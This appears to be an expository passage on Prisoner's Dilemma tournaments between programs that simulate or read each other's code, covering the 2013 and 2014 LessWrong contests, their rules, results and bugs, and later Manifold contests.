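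But suppose there are also prudent FairBots, which lose twice as many points as ε-grounded FairBots for the computation they use. A population of 96% ε-grounded FairBots, 3% always-cooperate and 1% prudent FairBots is then in balance, with all three averaging 2.97 points. Prudent FairBots make up for their extra losses by exploiting always-cooperate, which loses as much to them as it saves by not simulating. With ε = 0.01, always-defect would average only about 1.12. Under replicator dynamics, the shares circle around these values without settling at them. Prudent FairBots become more common after always-cooperate has spread and decline again once it is rare.

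## What happened in tournaments between simulating programs

The contest with rules closest to Slepnev's took place on LessWrong in 2014. Its programs could run perfect simulations of each other but could not read each other's code. The biggest difference is that each pair played 100 rounds instead of one.

### The 2014 rules

The organiser, who posts as tetronian2, received 11 programs written in Haskell. Each program had five seconds to choose each move and defected if it ran out of time. It had access to every earlier move in the match and could simulate its opponent as often as time allowed.

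The simulator was more flexible than Slepnev's because the program calling it could also supply a history of moves. For example, in round 1 a program could simulate what its opponent would do in round 100 if both had cooperated until then.

The payoffs were the usual ones except that defecting against a cooperator scored 5 instead of 4. Two programs that cooperated throughout a match scored 300 each, and two that always defected scored 100 each. Always-defect scored 104 against tit-for-tat, which cooperates with it only in the first round.

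Every program played a match against every other. The organiser then eliminated the lower-scoring half and repeated the process with the survivors, until one program was left or all the remaining ones tied. The organiser ran this whole procedure 1,000 times.

James Miller, who entered always-defect, had suggested the eliminations. In an ordinary tournament, a program can win by taking points from badly designed opponents. Miller argued that such opponents wouldn't last in nature or in a market, so a good strategy shouldn't depend on them.

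### The results

Two programs, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot, shared first place. VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot (VOFB) came third and TatForTit fourth.

| Outcome | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| **CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VOFB tied** | 963 |
| **TatForTit won alone** | 32 |
| **CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied** | 5 |

Always-defect never survived the first stage. The surviving programs nearly always cooperated with each other until the last few rounds, which earned them close to 300 points a match. Always-defect got little more than 100 from any opponent that retaliated.

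Always-defect had done much better in a trial before the deadline. One participant ran the organiser's sample programs together with TrollBot, which simulates its opponent and does the opposite. Always-defect came first, averaging 1,604 points in the first stage. It got 500 from always-cooperate and 500 from TrollBot, which cooperates with defectors. Some entrants expected the sample programs to take part in the real tournament, but the organiser left them out, so always-defect had few easy opponents.

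### Asking whether a defection would be punished

The three leading programs all tried to find out whether they could defect without being punished, and cooperated if they couldn't.

- **CheeseBot** simulated later rounds with a history in which it had defected in the current round. It cooperated if the opponent would punish this. It also ran its opponent against always-defect, and defected against any program that failed to defect there.
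- **VOFB** simulated the next round twice, once as if it had cooperated in the current round and once as if it had defected. It defected if the opponent would not punish a defection, or if a simulation didn't finish.
- **DavidMonRoBot** first checked whether its opponent used simulations at all, by running it against a program that never finishes. An opponent that answered in time was probably not simulating anything. DavidMonRoBot then looked a few rounds ahead for the most profitable moves. Against all other opponents, it played tit-for-tat.

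The programs had little code in common, but they cooperated with each other in every round.

In a repeated game, a simulating program can easily test how its opponent would respond to a defection by changing its own last move in the history it gives the simulated opponent. A simulating program has no obvious way to do this in a one-round game, as Filan and Oesterheld discussed, because there is no history to change.

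### Why looking ahead ends the recursion

A program can simulate a later round instead of the one it is in. If the simulated opponent also looks ahead, it simulates a still later round. This chain must stop by round 100, the last round, so the programs don't need random numbers to end it.

If a program and its copies each check two possible histories in every round, round 1 would still set off more than 10²⁹ simulations. VOFB avoids this by always defecting once either player has defected, so when it meets its copy, the simulation that starts with a defection ends at once and only the other continues. That leaves two simulations for each later round, or 198 in all, plus extra tests that VOFB runs in the final round.

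A program that can simulate its opponent can discover in advance that the opponent will defect in round 100, the known last round, and punish it in an earlier round. Without simulation, that defection is normally safe because nobody can respond to it.

A participant described a simple strategy that does this:

1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
2. In round 98, simulate the opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100, assuming that both players cooperate until then. If it would defect in either round, or a simulation runs out of time, defect.
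3. Otherwise, cooperate.

Two copies of the strategy cooperate in all 100 rounds. In round 98, each simulates how the other would play in rounds 99 and 100, where the strategy cooperates without simulating anything.

No other program can score more than 300 against this strategy. A player that first defects in round 98 or earlier gains 2 points in that round but loses at least 2 in each of the two or more remaining rounds, for a net loss of at least 2. A player that cooperates through round 98 but is set to defect afterwards gets 0 points in round 98 and at most 1 in each of the last two rounds, for a total of at most 293.

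Planning to defect only some of the time doesn't help either. Suppose a player defects in round 100 with probability x. The simulation reveals this with probability x, and the player then loses 7 points. Otherwise, the player gains an average of 2x points. The expected change is 2x(1 − x) − 7x, which is negative for any x above 0.

Checking from round 99 would be slightly too late with these payoffs. A player could defect in round 99 and score 5 and then 1, the same total as the two 3s it would get by cooperating. Its opponent would lose 5 points. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, defecting in round 99 would score only 4 and then 1, so checking from round 99 would be enough.

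The strategy doesn't work in a single-round game, because it needs an earlier round in which to punish a defection. Two programs that tried to copy each other's moves in round 100 itself would never finish, just like two plain copiers.

### Punishing too early

SimpleTFTseer used a similar idea but never survived the first stage. In every round, it simulated its opponent's move in round 100, assuming that both would cooperate until then. If the opponent would defect, SimpleTFTseer defected, even in round 1.

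Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat but always defects in the last round. The table compares three responses.

| Response | Own score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| **Play ordinary tit-for-tat** | 297 | 302 |
| **Defect from round 98** | 298 | 293 |
| **Defect from round 1** | 104 | 99 |

Defecting from round 98 punishes the opponent and earns 1 point more than tolerating its defection, while defecting from round 1 avoids a loss of 3 points but gives up almost 200.

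SimpleTFTseer and DavidMonRoBot missed out on almost 100 rounds of cooperation when they played each other. DavidMonRoBot defected in the last round against opponents that didn't simulate, and SimpleTFTseer didn't simulate in its own last round. SimpleTFTseer predicted that defection, so it defected from the start. Its author had meant to replace it with VOFB, but the organiser entered both by mistake.

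Simulating later rounds doesn't guarantee a fair outcome either. The participant who described the round-98 strategy also gave an equilibrium in which one player scores 400 and the other 100. The first defects for 80 rounds while the second cooperates, and they swap roles for the last 20. The second player accepts this because the first would otherwise defect in all 100 rounds, leaving the second with at most 100 points.

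### Winning by lowering other scores

The eliminations rewarded programs for outscoring their rivals, even if doing so lowered their own scores. In the 32 runs that TatForTit won, it reached the last three with CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot. It defected against CheeseBot in round 98 and won 298 to 293. It defected against DavidMonRoBot in round 99 and won 300 to 295.

TatForTit scored 598, DavidMonRoBot 595 and CheeseBot 593. If TatForTit had cooperated throughout, all three would have tied at 600. Its defections lowered its own score by 2 points, DavidMonRoBot's by 5 and CheeseBot's by 7. CheeseBot's author said that defecting in round 98 would be a stupid move in an ordinary repeated game but was a good deal in this tournament.

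TatForTit usually failed to get that far. It and VOFB defected against each other from early on, and each scored about 200 points less than if they had cooperated. TatForTit won only when VOFB had an unlucky first stage, usually because of VOFB's matches against the two programs that moved at random. In the four runs where TatForTit and VOFB both reached the second stage, they knocked each other out.

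The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses how a prize for the highest rank in a round-robin tournament can make it worthwhile to harm other entrants, an incentive that paying each entrant according to its own points would remove. The tournament's results are therefore weak evidence of which program scores most against a given opponent. CheeseBot did best by that measure, with the highest average in the first stage by a wide margin.

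### Timing problems

The five-second limit ensured that every match finished, but the programs also set time limits on their own simulations, and these caused unexpected results.

The worst problem was a bug, found by a participant before the deadline, that affected TrollBot's matches against a sample program called SmarterMirrorBot. TrollBot ran SmarterMirrorBot against a plain copier for up to 10 milliseconds. In that simulation, SmarterMirrorBot ran the copier against itself, also for up to 10 milliseconds, and this innermost simulation could never finish.

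TrollBot's limit expired first because it had started first. This should have stopped SmarterMirrorBot and left TrollBot without an answer. But the code that enforced the inner limit caught the signal meant for SmarterMirrorBot, treated it as its own, and reported that the innermost simulation had timed out. SmarterMirrorBot then cooperated, as its author intended. TrollBot received that answer, did the opposite, and won the 100-round match 500 to 0.

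The participant who traced the bug proposed a fix but warned that results could still depend on which of two timers happened to act first.

Some entrants used timing deliberately. TwoFacedTit ran its opponent against a plain copier and cooperated if this took more than 10 milliseconds. Its author reasoned that a slow opponent was probably simulating the copier, and might be simulating TwoFacedTit as well. Against faster opponents, TwoFacedTit played tit-for-tat but defected in the last round.

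A test like this depends on how busy the computer is. In two of the 1,000 runs, TwoFacedTit and VOFB stopped cooperating around the middle of their match. Participants suspected a processing delay, since TwoFacedTit used no random numbers. In one of these runs VOFB missed the final tie, and in the other TwoFacedTit was eliminated in the first stage, which it survived in the other 999 runs.

Another participant suggested waiting until the last possible moment to move, so that opponents wouldn't have time to simulate the program. Others objected that an opponent whose simulation times out may defect.

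### One round with readable code

A year earlier, Alex Mennen had run a one-round tournament on LessWrong in which programs could read each other's code. Many of them also ran that code to predict the opponent's move. Each program had ten seconds per game, and several used timers so they could stop a long simulation and defect.

Mutual cooperation scored 2, mutual defection 1, and defecting against a cooperator 3. A program that failed to return a move got the score for cooperating, while its opponent got the score for playing against a defector. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain by failing to finish or by making an opponent fail.

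*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three of 21 entries all ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. Each pair met only once, so luck mattered a lot. A participant later reran the tournament 100 times, and the rankings changed.

| Author or program | What the program did | Official score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margaret Sy** | Defected 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
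| **rpglover64** | Defected half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Defected half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| **selbram** | Copied its opponent if the opponent passed an extra test | 34 | 36.15 |
| **Quinn** | Waited nine seconds and defected, except against always-cooperate | 33 | 37.08 |
| **Always-cooperate (three entries)** | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 |

Sy's program cooperated in only one of its 20 official games. A program that defects 80% of the time has about a 7% chance of cooperating at most once in 20 games.

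Quinn's program came first in the reruns by defecting and stalling. An opponent that simulated it once had less than a second left, and one that simulated it twice ran out of time and scored 0 instead of the 1 point it would have got from mutual defection. Quinn's program still scored 1, so stalling helped it only by lowering a rival's total. Mennen's rule had removed the reward for stalling in a single game, but not in a tournament.

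Selbram's program was meant to cooperate with other copiers, but in the official run it defected against everyone. Another participant checked the programs that cooperated with it and found that nearly all of them would also have cooperated with a plain always-defect program. Nobody submitted an always-defect program, but it would probably have finished near the top.

Many of the more elaborate programs failed for mundane reasons. One crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code. Its author had tested it in a setting where some commands behaved differently. Another author ran into compatibility problems and removed most of the program's features shortly before the deadline.

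Some entrants also misjudged what others would do. One announced a program that would cooperate with anyone who cooperated with always-cooperate, but submitted one that defected against exactly those opponents. Another had seen more discussion of enforcing mutual cooperation than of exploiting easy opponents, so they submitted always-cooperate, guessing that the others would cooperate with it but might fail to cooperate among themselves.

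In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld described the early tournament as "a little bit nonsense", because many programs only looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He recalled that the winner contained such words but defected anyway. That description fits selbram's program, but the winner was Sy's, which ignored its opponents' code. The program that finished last cooperated with selbram's because selbram's contained the word "quine", which means a program that reproduces its own code. The last-place program would also have cooperated with a plain always-defect program, which contained none of the words it looked for.

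### How the ε-grounded FairBot would have fared

During the 2013 contest, a participant called solipsist posted the ε-grounded FairBot under the name MimicBot, five years before Oesterheld published it with proofs. Solipsist also noted that cooperation was the best reply to it for any ε below 1/2, which is the correct limit for that tournament's payoffs.

Another participant, So8res, proposed fixed-depth copiers and suggested that each entrant choose a different depth, preferably at random, so that no opponent could exploit the whole group. So8res's entry scored 33 points and averaged 32.93 in the reruns.

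A rough calculation shows why copying was a difficult way to win. With the 2013 payoffs, a program that cooperates with probability p against an opponent that cooperates with probability q scores 1 − p + 2q. Suppose ε is close to 0, so the FairBot copies almost every time. Compared with always-defect, it loses:

- 1 point against each of the three always-cooperate programs;
- half a point against each of the two programs that cooperated half the time;
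- 0.2 points against Sy's program.

That comes to 4.2 points. The FairBot gains about 1 point relative to always-defect whenever it meets a program that cooperates with it but would defect against always-defect. It would have needed at least five such opponents among the other 15 entries to finish ahead of always-defect. This was far from certain, because so many entries were random, unconditional or broken.

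### Later contests

Manifold, a prediction market site, later hosted contests for programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first limited each program to 240 characters. Filan took part in a Manifold contest for short JavaScript programs that could read each other's code. Programs that ran too long were disqualified, so simulating an opponent was risky. Many entries instead searched the opponent's code for a piece of text that meant it would cooperate. Filan thought such simple checks were better than nothing when programs had to be short and fast.

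Each entrant could submit up to three programs, and people could also bet on which program would win. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to bet on one program and use the other two to help it. The helpers would cooperate with the chosen program and defect against everyone else. They would probably do badly, but that wouldn't matter to someone who had bet on the chosen program.

A second Manifold contest allowed one program per person in each of three rounds. Every program played against a copy of itself, so always-defect would get only the mutual-defection payoff from that match. The organisers published all the programs after each round and kept them in later rounds. Entrants could therefore study some of their future opponents, and their earlier programs could help their later ones.

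*The Open Strategy Dictator Game* uses strategies written in ordinary language instead of code, and all the participants can read them. One player decides how to divide something with another, so the results wouldn't apply directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma.
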